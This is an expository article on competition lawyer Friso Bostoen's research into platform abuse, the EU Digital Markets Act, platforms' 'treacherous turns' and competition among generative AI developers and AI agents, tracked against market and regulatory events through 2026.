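# Friso Bostoen on competition in generative AI and foundation-model markets

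## Bostoen's earlier work on platforms and the EU rules it uses

Friso Bostoen is a competition lawyer at Tilburg University in the Netherlands who studies how the law should treat very large technology firms. Since 2024, much of his work has concerned generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and the foundation models it is built on. These are large AI models, trained on broad data, that other companies use to build products. He and several co-authors have asked whether a few firms will come to control these markets, as happened in web search and mobile software, and which European rules could prevent that. Their answers draw heavily on his earlier work on online platforms.

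Bostoen became an assistant professor of competition law and digital regulation at Tilburg University in May 2023. He had completed a doctorate at KU Leuven in 2021 and held a fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence. He is also a research fellow at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank that published his later work on AI agents. His chapter on AI and competition law in a Cambridge handbook came out in 2025, but it covers developments only up to January 2023 and leaves out generative AI.

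His book *Abuse of Platform Power* (2023) is about businesses such as app stores, marketplaces and search engines, which bring consumers and suppliers together. More users on one side attract more on the other, which in turn attracts more on the first. Bostoen argues that this loop, helped by learning from data and by the tiny cost of serving one more customer, can give a single platform most of a market. Once platforms are big enough, they tend to start making their own products and distributing them through the platform. The platform then competes with some of its suppliers and may have a motive to exclude them. It can remove a rival from the store or rank it low in the search results. This is an example of what competition lawyers call leveraging, where a firm uses its power in one market to distort competition in a neighbouring one.

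Bostoen argues that leveraging is too broad to serve as a legal category and that it covers several older, more specific abuses, each with its own test. These include tying (making one product available only together with another), refusal to supply, and margin squeeze, in which a firm charges rivals so much for something they need that they cannot compete with its own retail price. He updates these tests for online platforms but finds that they still miss some harmful conduct. To cover it, he proposes a category called "disruptive discrimination", which combines ordinary discrimination law with neglected cases about firms that cut off an existing customer. He also gives platforms considerable room to defend themselves, since they have to govern their own ecosystems and may have sound reasons for excluding someone, such as security and privacy. Ribera Martínez (2023), in *Book Review*, found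 the closing part on regulation cautious and the most theoretical of the book's three parts.

### Abuse of dominance and the Digital Markets Act

The ban on abuse of dominance, in Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is the older of the two legal tools Bostoen relies on. The European Commission has to prove a case in stages. It first defines a market, roughly the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. The editor of CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Defining Platform Markets* (2023) called this "perhaps the fundamental step in any antitrust analysis" and a continuing source of trouble. The traditional tools measure how customers respond to price, so they work poorly for a service that is free to its users. Next, the Commission must show that the firm is dominant in that market. Dominance itself is lawful, so the Commission must also prove an abuse, under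 the test for the particular kind of conduct. The firm can still offer a justification.

The Google Shopping case shows how hard it can be to prove abuse. Google demoted rival price-comparison services in its search results and displayed its own at the top, a practice known as self-preferencing. Bostoen observes that consumers may have got what they wanted faster, or may have lost services that had done a better job. Choice certainly shrank, but the long-term effect on innovation was difficult to establish. The Commission argued a general leveraging theory, which the EU's General Court reinterpreted as discrimination. The Commission's decision came almost seven years after it opened the investigation, and critics complain that the remedies changed little.

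The delay in acting against Google is longer when counted from the early 2000s, when it became the dominant search engine. *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI* (van der Veer and Bostoen, 2024) recounts that investigations began only in 2010 and the first decision came in 2017. By that stage, a platform may have entrenched its position or built a second one in an adjacent market. Network and learning effects then make it very hard to dislodge, and remedies are likely to fail. Van der Veer and Bostoen use this history to argue for acting early on generative AI, although their article ends by advising against new regulation for now.

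There were two delays, and they need different remedies. No authority was investigating for most of the 2000s, and a more alert one could have started sooner under existing law. After 2010, building and proving a contested case took up most of the next seven years, and shortening that period requires a rule that leaves authorities with less to prove.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, is a rule of this kind. It sets duties in advance, which the Commission can enforce without defining a market or proving an abuse. The duties apply only to firms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for a "core platform service" they provide. The DMA lists ten kinds of these services: online intermediation (which covers marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants,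 cloud computing and online advertising. The list does not name generative AI.

A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, runs an important gateway through which businesses reach end users, and enjoys an entrenched and durable position, or foreseeably will in the near future. The DMA attaches a numerical presumption to each of these criteria:

- **Significant impact:** yearly revenue in the EU of €7.5 billion or more for three financial years running, or an average market value of €75 billion or more in the latest of them. In either case the firm must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states.
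- **Important gateway:** in the latest financial year, 45 million or more people in the EU using the service each month, and at least 10,000 EU businesses using it over the year.
- **Entrenched position:** those same user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A firm that passes all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it as a gatekeeper. The firm may argue that it is an exception, but it must provide the evidence. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply. Among other things, it may not combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent. It must also let businesses promote offers, free of charge, to customers they acquired through the platform and conclude contracts with those customers elsewhere.

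The three-year requirement adds its own delay to the DMA. A service that won 100 million European users within a year would still fail the last threshold. The "emerging gatekeeper" route avoids this delay. The Commission must designate any provider of a core platform service that meets the three general criteria, even if it does not meet the numerical thresholds, and the third criterion also covers a position that is only foreseeable. The Commission has to investigate and weigh evidence on the firm's size and user numbers, network effects, advantages from data and scale, how hard users find it to leave, and whether the firm is active at several levels of the supply chain. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. An emerging gatekeeper takes on only the duties necessary to stop it from entrenching itself by unfair means.

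This route matters most for a young industry, but it requires some of the slow, contestable fact-finding that the thresholds avoid. Van der Veer and Bostoen left it out in 2024, when they equated an entrenched position with having more than 45 million users for three years.

Bostoen has doubts about how well the DMA works. In a November 2025 post on Bluesky, Bostoen (2025) wrote that US antitrust enforcement had done more to lower app store fees than EU antitrust enforcement and the DMA combined. A post is weak evidence, but the comparison is fair because US and EU enforcers targeted the same two companies, Apple and Google. In *A typology of platform power and its regulation*, Graef and Bostoen (2026) also count lengthy and complex enforcement among the remaining gaps in EU platform law. They would rather consolidate the existing rules, or give a single regulator the power to enforce them,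 than add new ones.

### The treacherous turn

The book deals with platforms that shut out suppliers. A platform can also hurt the people who depend on it without excluding anyone, by changing its prices or terms. Bostoen and Nicolas Petit, a law professor at the European University Institute, took up this problem in *Platforms' Treacherous Turn*, an essay from the summer of 2023. They define a treacherous turn as a unilateral change in a platform's price, terms or conditions that leaves users worse off, with no compensating gain in quality or quantity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used the phrase for an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. Antitrust specialists also call the platform strategy "open early, closed late".

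Google's app store is one of their examples. For a decade Google allowed developers such as Spotify to take payments outside the Play Store and so avoid its 30% commission. Then it began to insist on a cut of all in-app purchases.

A developer in that position has few alternatives, because the software it has written for Android and the reviews and customers it has gathered in the Play Store mostly don't carry over to another platform. Economists call this relation-specific investment, because it loses most of its value outside the relationship. Consumers are similarly stuck where switching is difficult. Bostoen and Petit argue that platforms are especially prone to exploit this. A platform that serves two groups needs many users from both to be useful to either, so the textbook advice is to attract them with subsidies at entry. The platform can't break even on those terms, so if it succeeds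 it must eventually go back on them. Standard-form contracts, which users accept without negotiation, allow it to impose new conditions at any time.

The authors write that this reversal happens "inevitably", which is too strong. Belleflamme (2025), in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?*, examined a similar claim, the writer Cory Doctorow's thesis that platforms always get worse as they mature, and found support for only part of it. Users sometimes win, as when Unity, whose software developers use to build video games, proposed new prices and backed down after strong opposition from developers. Li and Nilausen (2025), in *Gaming the ecosystem*, an article for the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon, conclude that even a fragmented user base can hold real bargaining power. Switching engines partway through a game is expensive, so the Unity case counts against treating users' tied-in investment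 as a sign that a reversal will be profitable.

Bostoen and Petit argue that existing law can't deal with profitable turns, mostly because it focuses on harm to competitors, while the main victims are customers. In the United States, charging a monopoly price is lawful. The nearest ground of liability is refusal to deal, where it helps the plaintiff if the defendant ended an existing relationship. The Supreme Court held against the ski operator Aspen Skiing partly because it had ended years of cooperation with its main rival. But the plaintiff must show injury to competition, which is difficult for a developer whose complaint is that it now pays more.

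EU law looks more promising on paper, since Article 102 expressly forbids unfair prices and trading conditions. But authorities have used that power sparingly because they do not want to become price regulators. In Europe too, cases therefore tend to be argued as refusals to supply, which carry a heavy burden of proof. In its case against Microsoft, the Commission emphasized that the company had withheld technical information of a kind it used to give Sun Microsystems. It first argued that this was a disruption of supply, which has a less demanding test, but abandoned the argument on appeal. Contract law is of little use to people with no power to negotiate. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 gives business users transparency and a notice period, which soften the effects of a platform turning against them but do not prevent it from doing so.

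Bostoen and Petit propose a "quasi-per se" rule aimed directly at the conduct. It would fall between the rule antitrust courts use to condemn some practices outright ("per se") and the full weighing of effects they apply to others (the "rule of reason"). The authority or plaintiff would have to show a threshold level of market power, and relation-specific investments could serve as evidence of it. In a competitive market, a platform that worsens its terms drives users away, so market power supports the inference that users will stay despite the change. The platform could then offer a business justification, which would have to be the only plausible explanation for the change. Inflation can explain a higher subscription price, but not an increase above the inflation rate. When Twitter banned links to the rival network Mastodon, it called them "potentially harmful", which Bostoen and Petit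 find not credible given Twitter's past practice.

A peer-reviewed version, *Antitrust rules and remedies against platforms' treacherous turns*, followed in the European Law Journal in 2024. According to its abstract, a platform is excused if it can advance "a plausible business justification", which sounds much easier than having to advance the only plausible one.

The market power threshold would also exclude some of the essay's own examples. Disney+ raised the price of ad-free streaming from $7.99 to $10.99, described in the essay as a 50% increase (it is about 38%). Because consumers can easily switch to Netflix and other services, an authority would struggle to show that Disney had the necessary market power.

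A platform with no good justification for changing its terms would have to keep the old ones for existing users but could set any terms for new users. The authors propose this remedy in reply to the strongest objection to their rule, which they raise themselves. Firms have legitimate reasons to change their terms, and a law that fixed those terms at entry would discourage experiments with business models and could, in the extreme, force a platform to work for free for ever. The remedy draws on Kodak, a US case in which the Supreme Court was willing to protect existing customers from a change that took them by surprise. People who join later know the terms, so they have no such complaint. On this view, the better terms also reward early users for taking a chance on an untried platform and helping it grow.

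That argument is more convincing for consumers than for businesses. Under the freeze, Spotify would go on avoiding the commission, while a music service that joined Google Play last month would pay 30%. This would give the older firm a competitive advantage. The remedy would also cost the platform more than the split between old and new users suggests, because almost everyone on a mature platform is an existing user and, by the paper's reasoning, the entry terms do not cover costs. A platform that expected the freeze might offer less generous terms from the start.

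Apple is an even harder case because some people gained from what it did. Bostoen and Petit list its App Tracking Transparency policy, which severely restricted developers' ability to track users for advertising, as a treacherous turn against developers, but many iPhone owners presumably welcomed it. The definition treats the welfare of users as a single quantity, and the essay gives no method for weighing a loss on one side of a platform against a gain on the other. Apple could argue that the policy protected privacy, which Bostoen's book accepts as a possible justification for exclusion. But Apple also sells advertising, and a court could take years to decide whether privacy was the only plausible explanation for the policy.

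## 2024: the case for and against early regulation of generative AI

Generative AI came into wide use at the end of 2022, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. By January 2024, the European Parliament was asking the Commission to consider bringing such services under the DMA. In February, Van der Veer and Bostoen published *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI*, which argues for early intervention, then against it, and concludes that it was too soon to apply the DMA.

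### Four layers and the money between them

They divide the industry into four layers. The first is infrastructure: specialised chips, cloud services that rent out computing power, and firms that collect and prepare data. Developers use this infrastructure to train foundation models, the second layer. The third is applications that use the models, such as a chatbot or a writing aid inside an office program. The last is the people and firms that use the applications, and their use can help improve the models.

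Few companies operate in only one layer. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its best model at the time, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ran on Nvidia's chips. The training data came from the open internet, third parties who licensed it and OpenAI's own users. OpenAI sells other developers access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs use it. With ChatGPT, it also competes with some of those developers for users.

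Large investments also link the layers. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was adding GPT-4 to its own products, including the Bing search engine. Google had invested $2 billion in Anthropic, the start-up behind the Claude models, and Amazon had invested $4 billion. Google also competed with Anthropic, with its own cloud, Gemini model and chatbot. Van der Veer and Bostoen call this mixture of rivalry and partnership "co-opetition". Start-ups could build leading models but could not afford the computing power, while established firms had plenty of it and wanted new features for their existing products.

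### Why act early

The case for intervention starts with a comparison to mobile phones. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had described generative AI as a "platform shift" like the one the iPhone began around 2007. Apple, Google, Microsoft and many others then competed to supply the operating system for mobile phones, and Apple and Google won. Users could at least choose between Apple's closed system and Google's open one, until Google began to close Android as well. In 2024, Meta's Llama models played the role that Android once had. Smaller firms could download them and build on them without paying to train their own, but Meta could stop releasing them.

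Van der Veer and Bostoen also ask whether there was a shift. A disruptive innovation displaces the firms that lead a market, while a sustaining innovation improves what those firms already sell. Google, Amazon and Facebook had risen during the previous shift and seemed to be gaining from this one. OpenAI was new, but it was so close to Microsoft that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was asking whether their partnership amounted to a merger. Generative AI therefore looked like a sustaining innovation. That weakens a standard objection to regulation, that it may deter newcomers from overturning a market, because deterrence does little harm if no newcomer is doing so.

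Little more than a year of evidence could not settle whether generative AI was a disruptive innovation. The answer also depends partly on how incumbents behave. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi argue that a firm that controls a digital ecosystem can promote innovations that suit its business and suppress those that threaten it. If they are right, a lack of disruption may result from market power, and regulators should not treat it as a fixed property of the technology.

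Harmful conduct is easy to imagine. A cloud company could deny a rival developer computing power (input foreclosure). A model developer could change its API and ruin the start-ups that rely on it. Something similar had already happened to some start-ups when OpenAI added features to ChatGPT that made their products redundant. The DMA would put duties only on the largest firms, so smaller ones might gain room to grow.

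### Why wait

One argument against early regulation was that the market was already lively. Van der Veer and Bostoen describe it as dynamic competition, in which an innovative product challenges existing ones, rivals respond, and their response starts another round. Google had just announced that Gemini outperformed GPT-4 on most measures. Chatbots had revived competition in web search, where it had long seemed dormant. Rivalry between models also spread to the concentrated cloud market, where companies competed to host the best models. After Microsoft backed OpenAI, Google backed Anthropic, and then Amazon did too.

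A badly timed rule could therefore slow competition among developers of generative AI and protect older services, such as search engines, from the competition those developers bring. Firms would take fewer risks and face higher compliance costs, which burden small firms most. This concern about small firms is a weaker objection to the DMA than to industry-wide rules because, as the authors note in the case for early regulation, start-ups would not have to comply with the DMA.

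Small firms mattered because small models seemed to be catching up. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's Llama outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Microsoft's Phi-2 then outperformed Llama with less than half as many. Stanford researchers spent under $600 to make Alpaca, which performed about as well as GPT-3.5. A leaked Google memo compared months of work, $10 million and 540 billion parameters at Google with weeks of work, $100 and 13 billion parameters elsewhere.

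These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-3 dated from 2020, and by early 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to cost, because training a small model on more text can take as much computing power. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on over four times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and needed more computing power in total. The Stanford team made Alpaca by adapting Llama, so the $600 didn't include what Meta had spent on Llama. Schrepel and Pentland (2023) had already observed in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* that small projects depended on wealthy companies to give them new models for free, unless they could raise the capital to train their own.

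Another reason to wait was that the DMA normally requires large user numbers for three years in a row before designation. In early 2024, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was the only major generative AI service that had existed that long. This reason no longer applies to ChatGPT, which completed its third full calendar year at the end of 2025.

Van der Veer and Bostoen conclude that authorities should enforce existing law if typical competition problems, such as input foreclosure, arise, and meanwhile study the sector so that they can intervene quickly. They argue that applying the DMA would be premature, because the EU based that law on long enforcement experience, which it lacked for generative AI. They accept that regulation can come too late, but in their view "at present, the mistake would be one of regulating too early".

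Their advice depends on how fast an authority can act once it sees a problem, and the Commission's case against Google was slow even after it began.

They returned to the subject in May 2024 in the competition law journal *Concurrences*, where they tested the comparison with earlier platforms. They asked whether the market is destined to evolve into a few ecosystems controlled by dominant platforms, when the right time is to regulate a new and quickly changing technology, and whether existing competition law is sufficient or this market needs its own instrument.

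### Where the market seemed to be heading

Many campaigners thought a few firms already controlled the market. Eight civil-society organisations, including the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the British campaign group Foxglove, made this argument in a joint submission to the Commission's 2024 consultation on generative AI. They wrote that the largest technology companies "own the servers; they hold the data; they run the stores". In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, published that February, the economist Cristina Caffarra also expected the "usual suspects" to dominate AI, at least in the medium term.

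The campaigners were particularly worried about partnerships. A start-up that competes too hard with its backer may lose the money and computing power it needs, and the backer has a reason not to undercut a company it has invested heavily in. A partnership can therefore weaken competition even if neither firm controls the other.

They wanted the Commission to start work at once on adding foundation models to the DMA, because the investigation and any legislation after it would take time. This is a good reply to van der Veer and Bostoen's point about the three-year requirement. That requirement governs which firms the Commission may designate, whereas the Parliament had asked about the list of services the law covers. A process begun in 2024 would have placed no duties on anyone for some time, and by the end of it the leading services might well have existed long enough to meet the requirement.

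The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra took a position between the campaigners and the advocates of waiting. In the first version of their paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), they found a strong tendency towards concentration, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A year later that lead had gone, and in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) they counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4.

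They took their rankings from a public leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model that leads another by Δ points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) chance of winning a comparison. In September 2024 OpenAI's best model had 1,316 points, Google's 1,300, xAI's 1,294, Anthropic's 1,270 and Meta's 1,266. OpenAI's model would therefore beat fifth-placed Meta's only about 57% of the time. OpenAI had also cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months, and many observers thought that the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models.

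Korinek and Vipra did not expect this competition to last without intervention. Each competitor has to pay the large fixed cost of training a model. If that cost grows faster than the market's revenue, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. Low prices may then be an early stage of a pattern in which platforms lose money for years, most of them fail, and the survivors raise their prices. Bostoen and Petit would also expect a treacherous turn in this setting. A developer could also become dominant if its private models are better at programming and research, because it can use them to build the next version faster than its rivals can.

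Whether generative AI repeats the history of search and mobile software depends partly on how much a model gains from having more users. Schrepel and Pentland thought that general-purpose chatbots gained a lot. More users provide more material for improving the model, and a better model attracts more users. The extra revenue also pays for exclusive data and more expensive training. They thought this effect weakens as a service grows, because each additional user improves the model less. They expected smaller gains for models that serve one industry, and smaller still for models adapted to one person or company.

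Korinek and Vipra considered user data a real advantage but not the main source of better models, and they saw little direct benefit to existing ChatGPT users when others joined. The evidence from 2024 favours their view. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google for 7%. If learning from users determined quality, OpenAI's models should have moved further ahead over the following year, but its rivals caught up. OpenAI still kept a large lead in users and revenue, and Korinek and Vipra point out that user inertia can protect a leader whose product is no longer much better.

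Schrepel and Pentland, like van der Veer and Bostoen, wanted to protect dynamic competition, and Schrepel co-edited the symposium in which *Two Views* appeared. Under Schrepel and Pentland's "innovation first" principle, governments would restrict innovation only in response to existing, documented risks. But the two still wanted severe penalties for practices that keep rivals from reaching users, such as exclusive contracts and tying. They advised against making access to large datasets a major focus. Van der Veer and Bostoen, by contrast, chose input foreclosure as their example of a problem that would justify action. An authority that followed only one pair's advice could miss harm at the other end of the supply chain.

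### The forecast against events in 2025 and 2026

The leading developers have continued to compete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still among them, and the two start-ups now compete directly for computing power. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to its investors in April 2026, claiming that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Microsoft now competes too, with its own models. Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that a revised agreement left Microsoft free to compete with OpenAI directly. Van der Veer and Bostoen's decision to let competition continue has held up well on this point.

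Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also survived, despite fears that they would vanish. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites a CMA count of at least 52 open-source models among those released between September 2023 and March 2024, against 21 that were closed or limited. Korinek and Vipra explained Meta's openness as a strategy for a latecomer whose first model was too weak to sell and whose income came from advertising. During 2025 Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, overtook Meta as the main source of strong open-weight models. The supply still depends on companies that may have good reasons to stop releasing them. Free weights also do not remove the need for the cloud. The AI Now Institute and its co-signatories noted that just hosting a model for many users is very expensive.

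Training a leading model has become more expensive, even as matching an older one has become cheaper. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding by the researcher Ben Cottier that spending on computing for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a leading model in 2026 would cost almost $4 billion, so the ability to build a model like Alpaca for $600 does little to help a new firm that wants to lead the market. In April 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on up to five gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. That sum covers running Claude as well as training it, so it is only indirect evidence of rising training costs.

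These contracts have made Anthropic depend less on any single cloud company but more on the large cloud companies as a group. Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow. Microsoft had already agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of computing from it, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. In the same month as the Amazon deal, Anthropic signed an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude. If one of them cut Anthropic off, Anthropic could still serve customers through the other two, although it would be hard to replace so much capacity at short notice.

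OpenAI has moved the same way, from a more restrictive starting point. Microsoft used to be its exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use this position to strangle it. Under an amended agreement announced in 2026, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, though Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner and normally gets new products first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also keeps a 27% stake and will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Amazon now also owns about 5% of OpenAI. It completed a $50 billion investment in the company, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

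Microsoft depends on OpenAI as well. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reported that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That is nearly twice the $13 billion investment that van der Veer and Bostoen had listed. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. As OpenAI's supplier, Microsoft would lose substantial revenue by foreclosing it, at least until Microsoft's own models could bring in a comparable amount.

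All this complicates the distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovation. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have become leading developers, and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in April 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the view that generative AI merely improves the incumbents' products. Yet the incumbents have kept a large part of the gains by investing in the newcomers and supplying them. Amazon and Microsoft have now invested in both companies. The campaigners' warning about weakened incentives therefore applies more widely than in 2024, although the race for computing power shows little sign so far that the two start-ups are competing less hard with each other.

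The authorities did little to bring about the looser terms, as far as the public record shows. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it opened a formal inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day because the partnership did not qualify for investigation under UK merger law.

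UK merger law applies when one firm acquires control of another or moves to a higher level of control. There are three levels, from lowest to highest: "material influence", control in practice and legal control. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved to a higher level. It concluded that Microsoft had not. The terms of the partnership kept changing during the review, and the CMA acknowledged, in a passage quoted by CIO Dive, that no "bright line" separates the relevant factors.

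The CMA's decision left the effects on competition unexamined. In a statement quoted in National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA stressed that it had not ruled out competition concerns. Van der Veer and Bostoen had relied on existing law to deal with problems as they arose, but in this case the CMA, which had been studying the sector closely, needed about 15 months to establish that its merger powers did not apply. An investigation into abuse of dominance would not have required a change of control, but it would have required proof that Microsoft was dominant and had acted to exclude a rival.

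## From late 2024: how firms could shut out rival AI agents or steer users through their own

In late 2024 Bostoen turned from AI models to AI agents in *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*, written with Jan Krämer, a professor of information systems at the University of Passau. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps for its user, with little supervision. To arrange a business trip, it might compare flights, check a calendar, book a hotel and pay. Bostoen and Krämer (2024) thought that agents could replace apps and search engines as the main way people reach online services. The companies that control today's access points could therefore lose a lot, and they also control much of what a rival agent needs.

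In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), Bostoen and Krämer saw a more immediate danger that an established firm might shut out other companies' agents to favour its own, or to protect an older business such as search. Later, an agent that has become powerful might shut out the shops and services that depend on it.

CERRE published both papers. Its members Meta, Qualcomm, Ofcom (the British communications regulator) and EETT (the Greek one) gave both projects "support and/or input", and the French regulator Arcep joined them for the second. According to both papers, the research met CERRE's rules on academic independence and the views are the authors' own. Meta and Qualcomm have a stake in the subject. Meta offers an AI assistant but has no phone operating system, so it benefits from attention to Apple's and Google's control of phones. Qualcomm sells chips that run AI on phones. However,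 the papers are not especially favorable to Meta, and one of the precedents they rely on is an antitrust decision against it.

### What a rival agent needs

An agent's developer has to supply the "agentic framework", the software that divides a task into steps, keeps track of them, chooses which model to use and turns the model's decisions into actions such as mouse clicks. Other companies can provide almost everything else, and any of them could engage in input foreclosure.

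Bostoen and Krämer found no shortage of foundation models in 2025, since developers could use either open-weight models or the APIs of closed ones. They worried that suppliers might later cut off or degrade this access in a treacherous turn. Suppliers have a motive to do so, since many are building their own agents. The continued release of open-weight models limits the danger, at least for agents that don't need the best model.

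A developer that lost access would have to train its own model, which requires computing power, data and skilled staff. The 2025 report describes computing power as concentrated but accessible. Nvidia alone makes the most powerful chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have most of the cloud market, but developers can still buy what they need. Skilled staff are scarce and expensive. Training data may be the larger obstacle, because more and more websites block the crawlers that collect text for AI companies. As freely available web data runs out, developers may need private data collections. Google owns YouTube and is unlikely to share its data. Others, such as the discussion site Reddit, sell licences, but if such licences became common and exclusive, latecomers might not find enough good data.

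That last step is still a hypothesis. Reddit has licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI. And an agent developer needs training data on this scale only if it builds its own foundation model, so the obstacle matters much less while it can use other companies' models.

The conclusion about computing power also needs qualifying. In *AI agents*, an opinion published on 17 July 2026, the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) said that running the models costs substantially more than training them. The cost grows with use, and it is higher for agents because they process a request in successive stages. A small developer can therefore rent enough computing power to launch an agent but struggle to pay for it once the agent becomes popular. The authority concluded that entering this market is easier than entering the market for training models, and that expanding is harder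 than entering.

Finally, an agent needs a device. Some gadgets are built for agents, such as Rabbit's R1, but unless they catch on, agents will have to work on people's phones and computers. Bostoen and Krämer give the example of someone who sees a sweater on a billboard and asks an agent to buy it and have it delivered when they are home. The agent needs the phone's camera to photograph the sweater, a shopping app or browser to order it, the phone's payment system to pay, and the calendar to find a delivery time. If the agent can't use one of these, the user has to step in.

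Companies have different reasons to refuse access to rival AI agents. A phone maker with its own agent may want to keep the camera and payment system to itself. A shopping app may refuse even if its owner has no agent, because a customer who asks an agent for a sweater no longer cares which app supplies it. The industry calls this the "DoorDash problem", after the American food-delivery service. Meta had already blocked some of Apple's AI features in its iPhone apps. Forcing Apple and Google to open their phones would therefore give agents access to features such as the camera, but would not oblige other companies to open their apps.

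Early agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic partly avoided the problem by using a browser as a person would, looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This requires no special permission from the phone maker and could be enough to order the sweater. But an agent confined to a browser can't read a calendar stored on the phone or wait in the background for a spoken command. Bostoen and Krämer expected agents to need much deeper access in future.

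Phone makers will also have a defensible reason to limit that access, because an agent that can see through the camera, read messages and spend money is dangerous if it makes mistakes or someone hijacks it. Regulators have already struggled to make Apple accept rival browser engines (the software that turns code into web pages), and Bostoen and Krämer expect agents to be far more complex.

### Getting in front of users

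A company can also let a rival's agent work properly and still keep it away from users. Bostoen and Krämer call this distribution foreclosure and use earlier European Commission cases to show how it might happen.

In decisions of 2004 and 2009, the Commission objected to Microsoft shipping Windows with its own media player and then its own browser. A company that pre-installs its agent on its own operating system would be doing much the same. The 2018 Google Android decision concerned phones that other companies made. The Commission found that Google had tied several of its apps together, including the Play Store, Search and Chrome. It also objected to Google paying manufacturers to install its search engine exclusively, but the EU's General Court later annulled that part of the decision because of problems with the evidence.

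Such payments have already appeared in the market for AI assistants. The 2025 report notes that Google was paying Samsung an "enormous sum" to pre-install Gemini. It also cites a claim by an executive at the AI search company Perplexity that Google had blocked Motorola from using Perplexity's assistant.

A company without an operating system can put its agent inside another popular service. The popular service was Google's search engine in the Google Shopping case and Meta's social network in Facebook Marketplace, decided in November 2024. The Commission treated Meta's integration of its classified-ads service into Facebook as tying.

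Pre-installation and integration are lawful in themselves but become abusive when they give a dominant firm a significant advantage that rivals cannot offset through other channels. For agents, the evidence of such an advantage is mixed. ChatGPT reportedly had 100 million weekly users in 2023, before Apple announced that it would build it into the iPhone. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for agents. Of the three, only Google has an operating system. The authority's definition of agents includes tools that write emails or create images, so the figure also covers much simpler products than Bostoen and Krämer had in mind. Still, it suggests that a company could become a leading provider without controlling phones. Newer companies may find this harder, since the authority found that firms unable to build their agents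 into widely used products face significant costs to reach users.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Bostoen and Krämer expected third-party agents to get no access to closed platforms such as messaging services. But WhatsApp was open to such agents when their report was published in July 2025. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke could chat with its users through the WhatsApp for Business API, which companies use to communicate with customers. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned every general-purpose assistant except its own, and from 15 January 2026 only Meta AI remained. Because Meta opened the platform and then closed it, the episode resembles a treacherous turn more than the permanently closed platform in the report.

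In December 2025 the Commission began investigating Meta for abuse of dominance, and in February it told the company that it might impose temporary measures. On 4 March Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban and announced in April that it intended to order access. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

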